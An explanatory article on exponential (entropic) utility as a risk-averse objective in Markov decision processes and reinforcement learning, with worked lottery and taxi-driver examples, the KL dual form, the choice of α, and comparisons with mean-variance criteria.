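# Exponential (entropic) utility in risk-averse sequential decisions, and why optimising it directly overflows

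## What is exponential utility, and what is it applied to?

Exponential utility is a rule for ranking uncertain outcomes. Economists use it to describe people who would accept a lower average income in exchange for a more predictable one. Researchers in operations research, control engineering and machine learning use it as an objective for agents (people, firms or programs) that make choices over many steps. The agent's total reward is random, and exponential utility scores it so that a shortfall lowers the score more than a surplus of the same size raises it. The size of this difference depends on a positive number α, called the risk-aversion coefficient. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) describes exponential utility as the most widely used risk criterion in sequential decision-making, mainly because the mathematics stays tractable.

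### A taxi driver's problem

Ronald Howard and James Matheson brought the criterion into sequential decision models in 1972 with *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Their example, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), is a taxi driver who works in three towns. In each town the driver can cruise for passengers or go to a taxi stand, and in towns 1 and 3 the driver can also wait for a call. Every choice leads to a trip that pays a fare and ends in one of the three towns. For example, cruising in town 2 is equally likely to bring a trip to town 1 for a fare of 14 or a trip to town 3 for a fare of 18. Going to the stand in town 2 has a 7/8 chance of bringing a fare of 16 for a trip that ends back in town 2, and otherwise brings a fare of 8 for a trip to one of the other towns.

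This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. The town is the state, cruising or going to the stand is an action, and the fare is the reward. "Markov" means that the chances of each next town and fare depend only on the present town and the chosen action, and the driver's earlier route makes no difference. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return, R, is the total reward from some starting point onward:

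R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

R is random even when the policy is fixed, because the trips are random. (Many models also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Here every fare counts in full.)

The problem is sequential because an action changes where the driver will be next. In town 2, cruising pays 16 on average and going to the stand pays 15, so a driver who cares only about the average and has one trip left should cruise. With many trips left, the same driver should go to the stand, because trips from the stand usually end in town 2, where fares are high.

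### From expected utility to the certainty equivalent

The usual objective in an MDP is the expected return, E[R]. It is the same for a certain reward of zero as for a coin toss that pays 1 or −1, since both average zero. But people often prefer one option to another with the same average. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare a 5% chance of 1,000 with a certain 50, and most people take the certain 50, although both average 50.

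Expected utility theory applies a utility function u to each outcome before averaging. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between random outcomes satisfy four axioms of rationality, there is a function u such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when E[u(X)] is greater than E[u(Y)]. If u is concave, so that its graph bends downwards, each further unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. The agent is then risk-averse, meaning it prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average.

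An expected utility has no natural units. Adding a constant to u, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes every score and leaves every preference as it was. The certainty equivalent turns the score back into units of reward. It is the sure amount c that the agent would value exactly as highly as the gamble, so that u(c) = E[u(X)], or

c = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]).

Exponential utility is the choice

u(x) = (1 − exp(−αx))/α, with α above 0.

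The function passes through the origin with slope 1, so near zero it is close to x. Above zero it flattens out, approaching 1/α without reaching it, and below zero it falls ever more steeply as losses grow. With α = 0.01, a gain of 100 has a utility of about 63, while a loss of 100 has about −172.

The certainty equivalent of a random return R follows in three lines. First take the expected utility:

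E[u(R)] = (1 − E[exp(−αR)])/α.

Then set it equal to the utility of a sure amount c. The 1 and the division by α cancel on both sides, which leaves

exp(−αc) = E[exp(−αR)].

Taking natural logarithms gives the entropic certainty equivalent:

c = −(1/α) log E[exp(−αR)].

Maximising c is the same as minimising E[exp(−αR)], since the logarithm preserves order and the minus sign reverses it. As α approaches zero, c approaches the plain average E[R]. α has units of 1/reward, so αR is dimensionless. An α of 0.001 per dollar therefore represents the same risk aversion as an α of 1 per thousand dollars, and a value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

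Strictly, the "entropic risk measure" is the negative of the certainty equivalent c, so it increases as the prospect gets worse. Many papers nevertheless use the name for c itself, including Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, who point out the distinction.

### Two lotteries with the same average

*Beyond Exponential Utility Functions* (Gosavi, Das and Murray, 2014) describes a manager choosing between two lotteries. Lottery A pays 900 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. Lottery B pays 900 with probability 0.8 and 500 with probability 0.2. Both pay 820 on average. B is less likely to pay 900 but never pays less than 500, and Gosavi and colleagues expect most managers to choose it.

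Take α = 0.001. For lottery A,

E[exp(−αR)] = 0.9 × exp(−0.9) + 0.1 × exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.3659 + 0.0905 = 0.4564,

and −1,000 × log(0.4564) is about 784. For lottery B,

E[exp(−αR)] = 0.8 × exp(−0.9) + 0.2 × exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.3253 + 0.1213 = 0.4466,

which gives about 806. An agent with this α would pay up to 22 to swap A for B, although the swap adds nothing to the average. The same steps with α = 0.01 give the last row of the table.

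| | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 820 | 820 |
| Variance | 57,600 | 25,600 |
| Certainty equivalent, α = 0.001 | about 784 | about 806 |
| Certainty equivalent, α = 0.01 | about 330 | about 654 |

(Gosavi and colleagues print 37,120 as the variance of B. The correct figure is 25,600, and the ranking by variance is the same either way.)

Lottery A's certainty equivalent drops from 784 to 330 because the top prize has almost no effect at α = 0.01. It contributes 0.9 × exp(−9), roughly 0.0001, to an expectation of 0.0369. The outcome of 100, which happens one time in ten, supplies the other 99.7%. The certainty equivalent is therefore very nearly 100 + log(10)/0.01, and raising the top prize from 900 to 9 million would increase it by only about 0.3. Few managers would have such preferences, which suggests that 0.01 is too large a coefficient for prizes of this size.

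Howard and Matheson showed the same effect on a whole policy. When α is zero or small, the taxi driver should go to the stand in every town. As α rises past about 0.1, the best policy switches to cruising in town 1. At about 0.17 it switches in town 3 as well, and from about 0.25 the driver should cruise everywhere. The last switch happens partly because the worst fare in town 2 is 14 for cruising and 8 at the stand. With one trip left and α = 1, cruising there has a certainty equivalent of 14.68 and the stand has one of 10.08. Their averages are much closer, at 16 and 15. Over a long run of trips, the certainty equivalent per trip under the best policy falls from 13.34 at α = 0 to 8.48 at α = 1.

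### The sign convention

From here on, α above 0 means risk aversion and the certainty equivalent is −(1/α) log E[exp(−αR)]. Much of the literature writes the same quantity as

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where negative β is risk-averse and positive β is risk-seeking. The two forms agree when β = −α. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, use the β form, and so do Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*. Yet *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), which appeared in the same month as *Beyond Expectation*, starts from the utility (1 − exp(−βt))/β, so that the same letter is risk-averse when it is positive. Other letters are no safer. Howard and Matheson write γ for the risk coefficient, and so do Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, who use β for the discount factor. Most papers on machine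 learning use γ for the discount factor.

A sign error reverses the agent's preferences. If β is set to 0.001 instead of −0.001 in the β form, the certainty equivalent is about 843 for lottery A and 832 for lottery B, so the agent prefers A, the riskier lottery. Both figures exceed the average of 820. A risk-averse certainty equivalent can't exceed the average, so comparing the two is a quick check on any formula or program. Gosavi and colleagues write the exponential objective with a positive coefficient, which makes it risk-seeking, and mention only after expanding it that the sign must be flipped to penalise variance.

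A second problem arises in algorithms that store β times an action's value instead of the value itself. When β is negative, this reverses the order of the actions. For example, with β = −0.001, rewards of 900 and 100 are stored as −0.9 and −0.1, so a program that picks the largest stored number picks the reward of 100. Jonnalagadda and colleagues also warn about this, and they compare actions in units of the certainty equivalent, where larger is better for either sign of β.

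### Learning without the probabilities

Howard and Matheson could calculate the driver's best policy because they had a table of every transition probability and every fare. A driver new to the area has only a growing log of trips, which records the town, the choice, the fare and the next town for each trip. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for good policies using records like these. Granados and Pacheco, for example, assume that the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the reward function and has to act to learn about them.

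The driver could use the log in two ways. A model-based method counts how often each choice led to each town, treats those frequencies as the missing probabilities, and then calculates as before. A model-free method skips the table and keeps a running estimate of how good each choice is, which it nudges after every trip:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (observed value − old estimate).

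If the driver's estimate of the fare from cruising in town 2 is 15 and the next such trip pays 18, a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate to 15.3. Over many trips, with a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimate converges to the true average of 16. This method doesn't require anyone to specify probabilities. The experience can also come from a simulator, which is the setting Gosavi and colleagues have in mind. It is often easy to write a program that simulates a factory or a fleet, but impractical to list the probability of every change of state it can produce.

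The same method works for exponential utility, but with a different quantity to average. To estimate the certainty equivalent of a day's work under some policy, a driver can record the returns R₁ to R_n of n days, average exp(−αR) over those days, and multiply the log of that average by −1/α. Most of the difficulties with the criterion arise because exp(−αR) can vary enormously from one day to the next and, for large totals, can overflow the computer's number format.

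### Where people use it

Howard and Matheson found the model "exceptionally useful" for deciding when to buy and sell in a commodity market. Many later applications are in finance and economics. The overview by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz covers portfolio choice, the dividends an insurance company should pay, and household saving, including the result that more risk-averse households save more at every date. In operations research, it lists inventory control and airline booking, where the airline must accept or refuse each fare request given the seats left. The engineering examples include robots that must reach a goal or move in physical contact with a person, and lane choice for autonomous vehicles. As the overview describes them, these are mostly mathematical models with a derived optimal policy or a solution algorithm, rather than systems in daily use.

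Recent papers in reinforcement learning list much the same fields and add healthcare. Their aim is usually to avoid rare disasters. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026) give a two-state example in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*. The safe action gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. The risky action gives a reward of 1 each time, but has a 1% chance of moving the agent permanently to a state where the reward is −10 per step. That state is worth −100 when later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The expected return is slightly higher for the risky action, at 0.917 compared with 0.826. With a risk coefficient of 0.1, applied afresh at each step, the risky action is worth about −47.6 and the safe action 0, so the agent chooses the safe action. The paper also mentions an application to the alignment of large language models.

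In some of these fields, the certainty equivalent itself matters as well as the policy that maximises it. Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, point out that in finance it can be the value of a portfolio or the price of a derivative that a trader is hedging, so an error in it means a wrong valuation. In one of their test problems, which has an exact solution, a trader may hold any quantity of a stock whose price changes at each step by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean μ and variance σ². Under exponential utility, the best holding is μ/(ασ²) shares, regardless of the current price or the number of steps left.

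## What kind of risk aversion does it express?

Exponential utility gives an agent the same aversion to a given gamble at every level of wealth. A person with this utility who refuses a bet when nearly broke would also refuse it after inheriting a million dollars. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. This property makes the criterion easy to work with, but it is also the reason for several objections to the criterion.

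### Constant absolute risk aversion

The second derivative of a utility function, u'', measures how sharply its graph bends. It can't measure risk aversion alone, because rescaling u changes it without changing any preference. Dividing by the slope u' removes the arbitrary factor. The resulting ratio, −u''/u', is the Arrow–Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion, named after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. Pratt (1992), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, a reprint of an article from 1964, relates risk aversion to the risk premium, which is the amount of average return a person would give up to be rid of a risk. For exponential utility,

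u'(x) = exp(−αx) and u''(x) = −α exp(−αx), so −u''(x)/u'(x) = α

for every x. Logarithmic utility, u(x) = log x, has a ratio of 1/x instead, so its risk aversion halves when wealth doubles.

The same constancy holds for gambles of any size. Write C(R) for the entropic certainty equivalent of a return R, and add a sure amount m to every outcome. The factor exp(−αm) is a constant, so it comes out of the expectation:

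C(R + m) = −(1/α) log(exp(−αm) E[exp(−αR)]) = C(R) + m.

Under exponential utility, adding a sure amount m to every option raises every certainty equivalent by m and leaves the ranking unchanged. This property is called translation invariance, or cash invariance. At α = 0.001, an agent would pay about 22 to swap lottery A for lottery B, whether it has nothing or 10,000 in the bank. Under logarithmic utility, an agent with nothing else would pay about 78 for the swap, and one with 10,000 in the bank would pay about 1.60. In a sequential problem, the reward already collected adds the same sure amount to every remaining option, so it doesn't affect later choices.

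The certainty equivalent is also additive across independent risks. If Z is independent of R, the expectation of the product exp(−αR) exp(−αZ) is the product of the expectations, so C(R + Z) = C(R) + C(Z). *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (Cominetti and Torrico, 2013) gives an example of what can happen without this property. A driver scores each route by its mean travel time plus one standard deviation, and lower is better. Road X has a mean of 11 and a variance of 1, so it scores 12. Road Y has a mean of 10 and a variance of 5, so it scores about 12.24, and the driver takes X. Now suppose both routes continue along the same road, which has a mean of 10 and a variance of 2 and is independent of X and Y. The totals are about 22.73 via X and 22.65 via Y, so the driver switches to Y.

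### Why no other curved utility has this property

Within expected utility theory, translation invariance holds only if the utility function is linear or exponential. Cominetti and Torrico prove this for costs, and the outline below adapts their argument to rewards.

Suppose u is continuous and strictly increasing, and choose its free constant so that u(0) = 0. Take a lottery that pays z with probability p and otherwise nothing, and let ε be its certainty equivalent:

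u(ε) = p u(z).

Now add m to both outcomes. Translation invariance requires the new certainty equivalent to be m + ε:

u(m + ε) = p u(m + z) + (1 − p) u(m).

Using the first equation to eliminate p from the second gives

u(z) [u(m + ε) − u(m)] = u(ε) [u(m + z) − u(m)].

Let p shrink to zero, so that ε shrinks with it, and divide both sides by ε. The differences that involve ε become slopes. If we also scale u so that u'(0) = 1, the equation becomes

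u(m + z) = u(m) + u'(m) u(z).

The left side doesn't change when m and z trade places, so the right side can't change either. Equating the two versions and rearranging gives

(1 − u'(m))/u(m) = (1 − u'(z))/u(z)

for all nonzero m and z. Both sides must therefore equal a single constant, α, which means that u' = 1 − αu. The only solutions that pass through zero are u(x) = (1 − exp(−αx))/α and, when α = 0, u(x) = x.

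The result goes back to Gerber, who assumed a smooth utility function. Cominetti and Torrico assume only that u is continuous and increasing, and derive the smoothness. So if an agent follows expected utility theory, and adding the same sure amount to every option doesn't change its choices, the only parameter left to set is α. The proof also allows a negative α, which makes the agent risk-seeking.

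### From the average to the worst outcome

As α approaches zero, C(R) approaches the average return, and it falls as α increases. Suppose the worst outcome is w, with probability p. Then E[exp(−αR)] is at least p exp(−αw), because the other outcomes only add to it, and at most exp(−αw), because no outcome is worse than w. Taking logarithms gives

w ≤ C(R) ≤ w + log(1/p)/α.

As α grows, the last term vanishes and the certainty equivalent approaches the worst possible outcome. The term depends on that outcome's probability p only through log(1/p), which is 2.3 for a chance of one in ten and 13.8 for one in a million. Making α six times as large is therefore enough to bring the upper limit as close to a one-in-a-million disaster as it was to a one-in-ten disaster. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes behaviour in the risk-averse range as conservative,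 limiting potential losses however large the best reward is.

### A cautious choice of probabilities

The same certainty equivalent has a second form, in which the agent is neutral towards risk but doubts its own probabilities. Let P be the agent's probabilities and Q any alternative set. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence, or relative entropy) measures how far Q is from P:

KL(Q, P) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)),

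where the sum runs over the outcomes x. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if Q allows an outcome that P rules out. The dual form of the certainty equivalent is

C(R) = minimum over Q of { E_Q[R] + KL(Q, P)/α }.

An imagined opponent picks Q to make the average return as low as possible, but pays a penalty for moving away from P. To see why the minimum equals C(R), define a particular alternative Q* by

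q*(x) = p(x) exp(−αx)/E_P[exp(−αR)].

Each outcome keeps its original probability times a factor exp(−αx), and the denominator makes the total equal 1. Substituting q* into the definition of KL(Q, Q*) and dividing by α gives, for every Q,

E_Q[R] + KL(Q, P)/α = C(R) + KL(Q, Q*)/α.

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*, so Q* is the minimiser and the minimum value is C(R). The standard name for this reweighting is the Esscher transform, as given in *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (Qiu, Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the criterion to quantum computing.

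For lottery A, which pays 900 nine times in ten and 100 otherwise, the two terms of the dual form are as follows.

| α | Reweighted chance of 100 | Reweighted mean | Penalty, KL/α | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10.7% | 814 | 3 | 817 |
| 0.001 | 19.8% | 741 | 43 | 784 |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 102 | 228 | 330 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 100 | 23 | 123 |

At α = 0.001, the agent acts as though the bad outcome were about twice as likely as it believes, and at α = 0.01, as though that outcome were practically certain. When α is very small, the penalty for moving away from P is so large that Q* stays near P, and the certainty equivalent therefore approaches the mean.

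### Robustness to a wrong model

Economists use the dual form to describe decisions made when the model may be wrong. P is the decision-maker's best model, and the alternatives Q are models that might be right instead. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced these "multiplier preferences" in 2001, and *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) describes them as used throughout macroeconomics and finance. They are mathematically the same as exponential utility, so the same choices can come from dislike of risk or from distrust of the model. *InFlow* (2026), which applies the criterion to seasonal energy storage, treats the coefficient as a penalty on distrust of the model.

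Because C(R) is a minimum, the dual form gives a guarantee. For every alternative Q,

E_Q[R] ≥ C(R) − KL(Q, P)/α.

For lottery A at α = 0.001, any true distribution with a divergence of 0.043 or less from P has a mean of at least 784 − 43 = 741. But α doesn't set a fixed radius of protection, as *InFlow* also points out. At the same α, the worst case has a divergence of 0.043 for lottery A and 0.015 for lottery B. To use a fixed radius, an agent can instead judge each plan by its lowest E_Q[R] over all Q within a chosen divergence of P. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) calls these constraint preferences and relates the two approaches by treating 1/α as a Lagrange multiplier, the value at which the limit on divergence just binds. The two approaches can produce the same observed behaviour, but they rank plans differently.

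The guarantee doesn't cover events that the model leaves out. If P gives no probability to a market closure, any Q that gives one positive probability has infinite divergence from P, so the imagined opponent will never choose it. A large α therefore makes the agent cautious only about the disasters in its model.

Savage's Sure Thing Principle gives a reason to use KL divergence as the penalty. The principle requires that if two options give identical results in some event, the choice between them depends only on what happens outside that event. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) cites a theorem by Tomasz Strzalecki under which, in the paper's setting, the principle holds if and only if the penalty is a KL divergence.

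### Choosing α

Decision analysts usually work with the reciprocal 1/α, the risk tolerance, because it is in units of reward. Decision Science News' *Risk tolerance* reproduces a one-question method from Bob Clemen, who teaches it in the textbook *Making Hard Decisions*: what is the largest x for which you would accept an even chance of winning x or losing x/2? The answer is approximately the risk tolerance. Under exponential utility, the person is indifferent when

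½ exp(−αx) + ½ exp(αx/2) = 1,

which gives αx ≈ 0.96, so the answer is about 4% too low. Someone whose limit is $1,000 has an α of roughly 0.001 per dollar. By the same test, the manager with α = 0.01 would refuse an even chance of winning 100 or losing 50.

Smith (2004) reports two rules of thumb for a company's risk tolerance in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*. Ronald Howard interviewed executives and typically found a risk tolerance of about one-sixth of the book value of the firm's equity, and two of his associates recommend about 20% of its market value. Smith argues that both are far too cautious for a large firm with many shareholders. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the firm bears only that fraction of its gambles, and so would want the firm's risk tolerance to be their own divided by s. For example, someone with a tolerance of $20,000 and one-millionth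 of the shares would want the firm to have a tolerance of $20 billion.

A reinforcement learning agent has no one's preferences to start from except its designer's. Jonnalagadda and colleagues first train a risk-neutral policy, estimate the mean μ and variance σ² of its return, and set

α = ρ|μ|/σ²,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of risk aversion. The ratio |μ|/σ² has the same units as α, so α adjusts when the unit of reward changes. A fixed number doesn't. Lottery A is worth about $784 at α = 0.001 per dollar. If a program switches to cents and keeps the number 0.001, the lottery is worth only about $123, because 0.001 per cent is 0.1 per dollar.

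The rule still needs checking. With ρ = 1, lottery A gets an α of about 0.014 and a certainty equivalent of only 262, although the average prize is 820. Adding a constant to every return also changes |μ| and therefore α, although translation invariance implies that it should have no effect. Jonnalagadda and colleagues supplement the rule by estimating higher-order terms and trying several values of α. In their test on share portfolios, they picked α = 0.01 because it gave the best ratio of return to volatility in a validation year. Over the next three years, the portfolios with α of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 returned 22%, 24% and 46%, and their largest falls from a peak were 23%, 13% and 25%. So a larger α didn't reliably produce a more cautious result.

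Murray, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hedging*, train a single neural network to hedge financial portfolios at many levels of α, with α as one of its inputs. A trader can then choose α after training and change it when markets become volatile.

### Objections

The most common complaint is that risk aversion unrealistically stays the same at every level of wealth. In the earlier trading problem, where the best holding is μ/(ασ²) shares, a trader with $1,000 and one with $1 billion should buy the same number. Most people would take more risk after a large inheritance. Cominetti and Torrico accept this point for finance but find translation invariance very plausible for route choice, where a fixed delay at the end of every route is no reason to change roads. A designer can also set α according to wealth before the problem starts, as the rules of thumb for companies do. Letting α vary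 with the state during the problem is harder. Murray and colleagues note that the objective then loses its time consistency, so a plan that is best at the start may no longer be best later.

A more damaging objection comes from a theorem Matthew Rabin published in 2000, which shows that under expected utility, even mild aversion to small gambles implies an absurd aversion to large ones. If someone with exponential utility refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, their α must be at least about 0.00091 per dollar. Suppose they are then offered an even chance of losing L or gaining G. They want to minimise E[exp(−αR)], which equals 1 if they refuse. If they accept, the possible loss alone contributes ½ exp(αL). This reaches 1 when L is log(2)/α, which is at most about $763, so they must refuse to risk that much even if G is a trillion dollars.

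This happens because the utility of gains cannot exceed 1/α. At α = 0.001, a 50% chance of winning a prize is worth less than $693, however large the prize.

One standard way around Rabin's theorem is to define utility over gains and losses instead of total wealth. A person who refuses a small bet then need not refuse it at other levels of wealth, which is a premise of Rabin's argument. This doesn't help exponential utility, which ranks bets the same way under both definitions. Giving up expected utility may not help either, since *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to it.

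Exponential utility is better treated as a design choice for stakes of a known size than as a way to describe a person's attitude to both small and large bets with one α. With a risk tolerance of $100,000, an agent accepts an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $101. The possible loss must exceed about $69,000 before the agent refuses an even bet however large the prize. It is almost neutral towards small risks, which is reasonable if those risks don't matter to its designer.

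The last objection is that the value of a gamble doesn't grow in proportion to its size. Financial mathematics calls a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions: a prospect that always pays more is no riskier, adding cash reduces the risk by that amount, merging two positions creates no extra risk, and doubling a position exactly doubles its risk. The entropic risk measure, −C(R), fails the last two. At α = 0.001, one ticket for lottery A is worth about 784, and two tickets with independent draws are worth twice that, about 1,569. Two tickets for the same draw, which win or lose together, are worth only 1,467.

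The measure does satisfy convexity, a weaker condition that *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) explains as the requirement that diversification reduces risk. A portfolio split equally between X and Y is worth at least the average of C(X) and C(Y). This follows from the dual form because, for each fixed Q, E_Q[R] + KL(Q, P)/α is a linear function of R plus a constant, and a minimum of such functions is concave.

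No risk-averse utility function can provide both exact scaling and translation invariance. *Risk Management with Tail Quasi-Linear Means* (2019) shows that exact scaling requires a power, logarithmic or linear utility, whereas translation invariance requires an exponential or linear one. Only linear utility, which ignores risk, meets both requirements. Murray and colleagues reject the scaling condition and argue that the risk of a position should grow faster than its size. The two tickets for the same draw fit that argument, because one bad draw makes both pay 100 instead of 900.

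## How does it differ from mean-variance and other risk criteria?

The mean-variance objective scores a policy by its expected return minus a multiple of the variance of the return. It goes back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on share portfolios. It closely approximates exponential utility when α is small, and the two agree exactly when returns are normally distributed. In other cases they can rank policies in opposite orders, because variance counts an unusually large gain as a risk.

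### Expanding the certainty equivalent

Let μ be the mean of R and D = R − μ its deviation from the mean. By translation invariance,

C(R) = μ − (1/α) log E[exp(−αD)].

Expand the exponential as a power series. The term in E[D] drops out because D averages zero:

E[exp(−αD)] = 1 + (α²/2) E[D²] − (α³/6) E[D³] + …

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/α gives

C(R) = E[R] − (α/2) Var[R] + (α²/6) E[D³] − …

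The first two terms are a mean-variance objective with a penalty of α/2 per unit of variance. The next term contains the third central moment, E[D³], which is negative for a distribution with a long tail of losses and positive for one with a long tail of gains. If two such distributions have the same mean and variance, exponential utility therefore ranks the one with the long tail of gains higher, while a mean-variance objective ranks them equally.

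For a normal distribution with variance σ², E[exp(−αD)] is exactly exp(α²σ²/2), so the expansion stops at the variance:

C(R) = μ − ασ²/2.

This explains why the trader's best holding is μ/(ασ²) shares. At each step, h shares have a certainty equivalent of hμ − αh²σ²/2, which is largest at that value of h. With normal returns, mean-variance is exact for every α. In general, it is effectively the limit of zero risk aversion, as Jonnalagadda and colleagues describe it.

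The payoffs of lotteries A and B are far from normally distributed. A pays 900 with probability 0.9 and 100 otherwise, and B pays 900 with probability 0.8 and 500 otherwise.

| | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.001: exact certainty equivalent | 784 | 806 |
| Mean and variance only | 791 | 807 |
| With the third moment | 785 | 806 |
| α = 0.01: exact certainty equivalent | 330 | 654 |
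| Mean and variance only | 532 | 692 |
| With the third moment | −82 | 590 |

At α = 0.001 the approximation is good. At α = 0.01 it overvalues A by about 200. Adding the third term makes the error worse, giving −82 for a lottery that never pays less than 100. Further terms don't help, because the series for A converges only when α is below about 0.0048.

### Turning down a free gift

Suppose someone offers an agent with α = 1 an even chance of 0 or 10. The mean is 5 and the variance is 25, so the mean-variance score is 5 − 12.5 = −7.5. Refusing scores 0, so the agent refuses, although accepting can't leave it worse off. Under exponential utility, the offer is worth −log(½ + ½ exp(−10)), or about 0.69, so the agent accepts.

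The fault appears whenever an outcome is too far above the mean. Take an outcome x with probability p and raise it by a tiny amount ε. The mean rises by pε and the variance by about 2p(x − μ)ε, so the score changes by

pε [1 − α(x − μ)].

This is negative if x is more than 1/α above the mean, so a larger prize then lowers the score. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the same limit as the boundary of the region where mean-variance ranks larger payoffs higher. It also reprints an example by Maccheroni and colleagues with four equally likely outcomes, in which an agent that maximises the mean minus the variance prefers payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 5.

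Maccheroni and colleagues repair the mean-variance score by ignoring gains above a cap, which depends on α and on the gamble. For the free gift the cap is 2, and the score becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But the agent is then indifferent between prizes of 10 and a million, and in the example with four payoffs it has no preference between 4 and 5. Wang and colleagues modify the objective again so that every increase in a payoff raises the score by at least a chosen amount. Under exponential utility, the agent always prefers the larger prize, though only slightly when both prizes are far above 1/α.

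In a sequential problem, an agent can reduce its variance by giving up reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a two-step problem in which the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses whether to take a further 1. If it always takes the 1, the total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it takes the 1 only after a first reward of 0, the total is always 1. When α is above 4, the second policy has the higher mean-variance score, even though it gives up a reward of 1 whenever the first step went well. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn more generally that a decision-maker who is unexpectedly far ahead may look for losses.

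### Optimising the variance of the total

Measuring the variance of a fixed policy is easy. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, present a method published by Matthew Sobel in 1982. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s and M(s) the expected square of the return. If the next reward is r and the next state is s′, then without discounting

M(s) = r² + 2r E[V(s′)] + E[M(s′)],

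and the variance is M(s) − V(s)².

Finding the best mean-variance policy is much harder. The variance of the return from a state s is the average variance from the possible next states plus the variance of the expected returns across those states. Making one later state safer may also lower its expected return, widening the gap between it and the others. The variance from s can then increase, so improving each state separately isn't enough.

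Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has a mean of at least one given number and a variance of at most another. Their proof encodes the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with the same sum. In their MDP, the process stops immediately with probability ½, for a return of zero. Otherwise it passes through one state for each integer, where the agent chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel, which is possible only if the list can be split this way.

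The same construction works for a variance penalty. If the gains minus the losses equal S, the mean is S/2, the variance is S²/4 and the score is S/2 − αS²/8. When α is above 4, the score is negative for every nonzero integer S. The best possible score is therefore 0 if the integers can be split equally and negative if they can't.

The problem becomes manageable when rewards are small integers, because the algorithm can treat the reward collected so far as part of the state. With rewards between −K and K and T steps, each original state has at most 2KT + 1 possible totals, or 10,001 when K is 100 and T is 50. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this larger model to approximate the best trade-offs between mean and variance to any chosen accuracy, in time polynomial in K.

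Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, start from the fact that the variance is the smallest value of E[(R − y)²] over all numbers y, which it reaches when y is the mean. The problem is then to choose both y and a policy to maximise

E[R − (α/2)(R − y)²].

For a fixed y this is an ordinary MDP, again with the accumulated reward added to the state. Their algorithm solves this MDP, sets y to the mean return of the resulting policy, and repeats until nothing changes. The score never falls, but the algorithm may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. In their experiments, it found the global optimum for portfolio selection and for a queueing problem, but only local optima for inventory management.

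### Variance of single rewards

Some papers penalise the variance of individual rewards instead of the variance of their total. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, call this reward volatility and define it as the average squared distance between a single reward and the policy's mean reward per step. Their motivation is that a bank monitors its trading positions daily and can't wait until the end of the year to find out whether gains and losses cancelled.

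A policy that receives rewards of 10 and −10 alternately for an even number of steps always totals zero, so its return has no variance, but its reward volatility is 100. Bisi and colleagues prove that if each step's reward is discounted by a factor γ relative to the one before, the variance of the return is at most the reward volatility divided by (1 − γ)². Low volatility therefore guarantees low variance, but at γ = 0.9 the bound on the variance is 100 times the volatility.

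Reward volatility is easier to optimise because the squared distances add up over time, as rewards do. But it also penalises rewards that vary over time in a perfectly predictable way. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, give the example of a trader selling a large holding. The expected losses are larger at the start, when most of the holding is still unsold, and a penalty on reward volatility would push the trader to even them out. Their measure instead compares each reward with its expected value at that step. This removes the penalty for predictable changes but still penalises unexpected gains, so they also propose a version that penalises large gains less.

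### Replacing exponential utility with a variance penalty

Gosavi and colleagues argue that agents should use a variance penalty instead of exponential utility, which they say is impractical to compute, mainly because the exponentials overflow. They also object that the exponential objective is infinite over infinitely many steps, so policies can't be compared. But their formula divides by the number of steps, and the result is finite for all four policies in their example.

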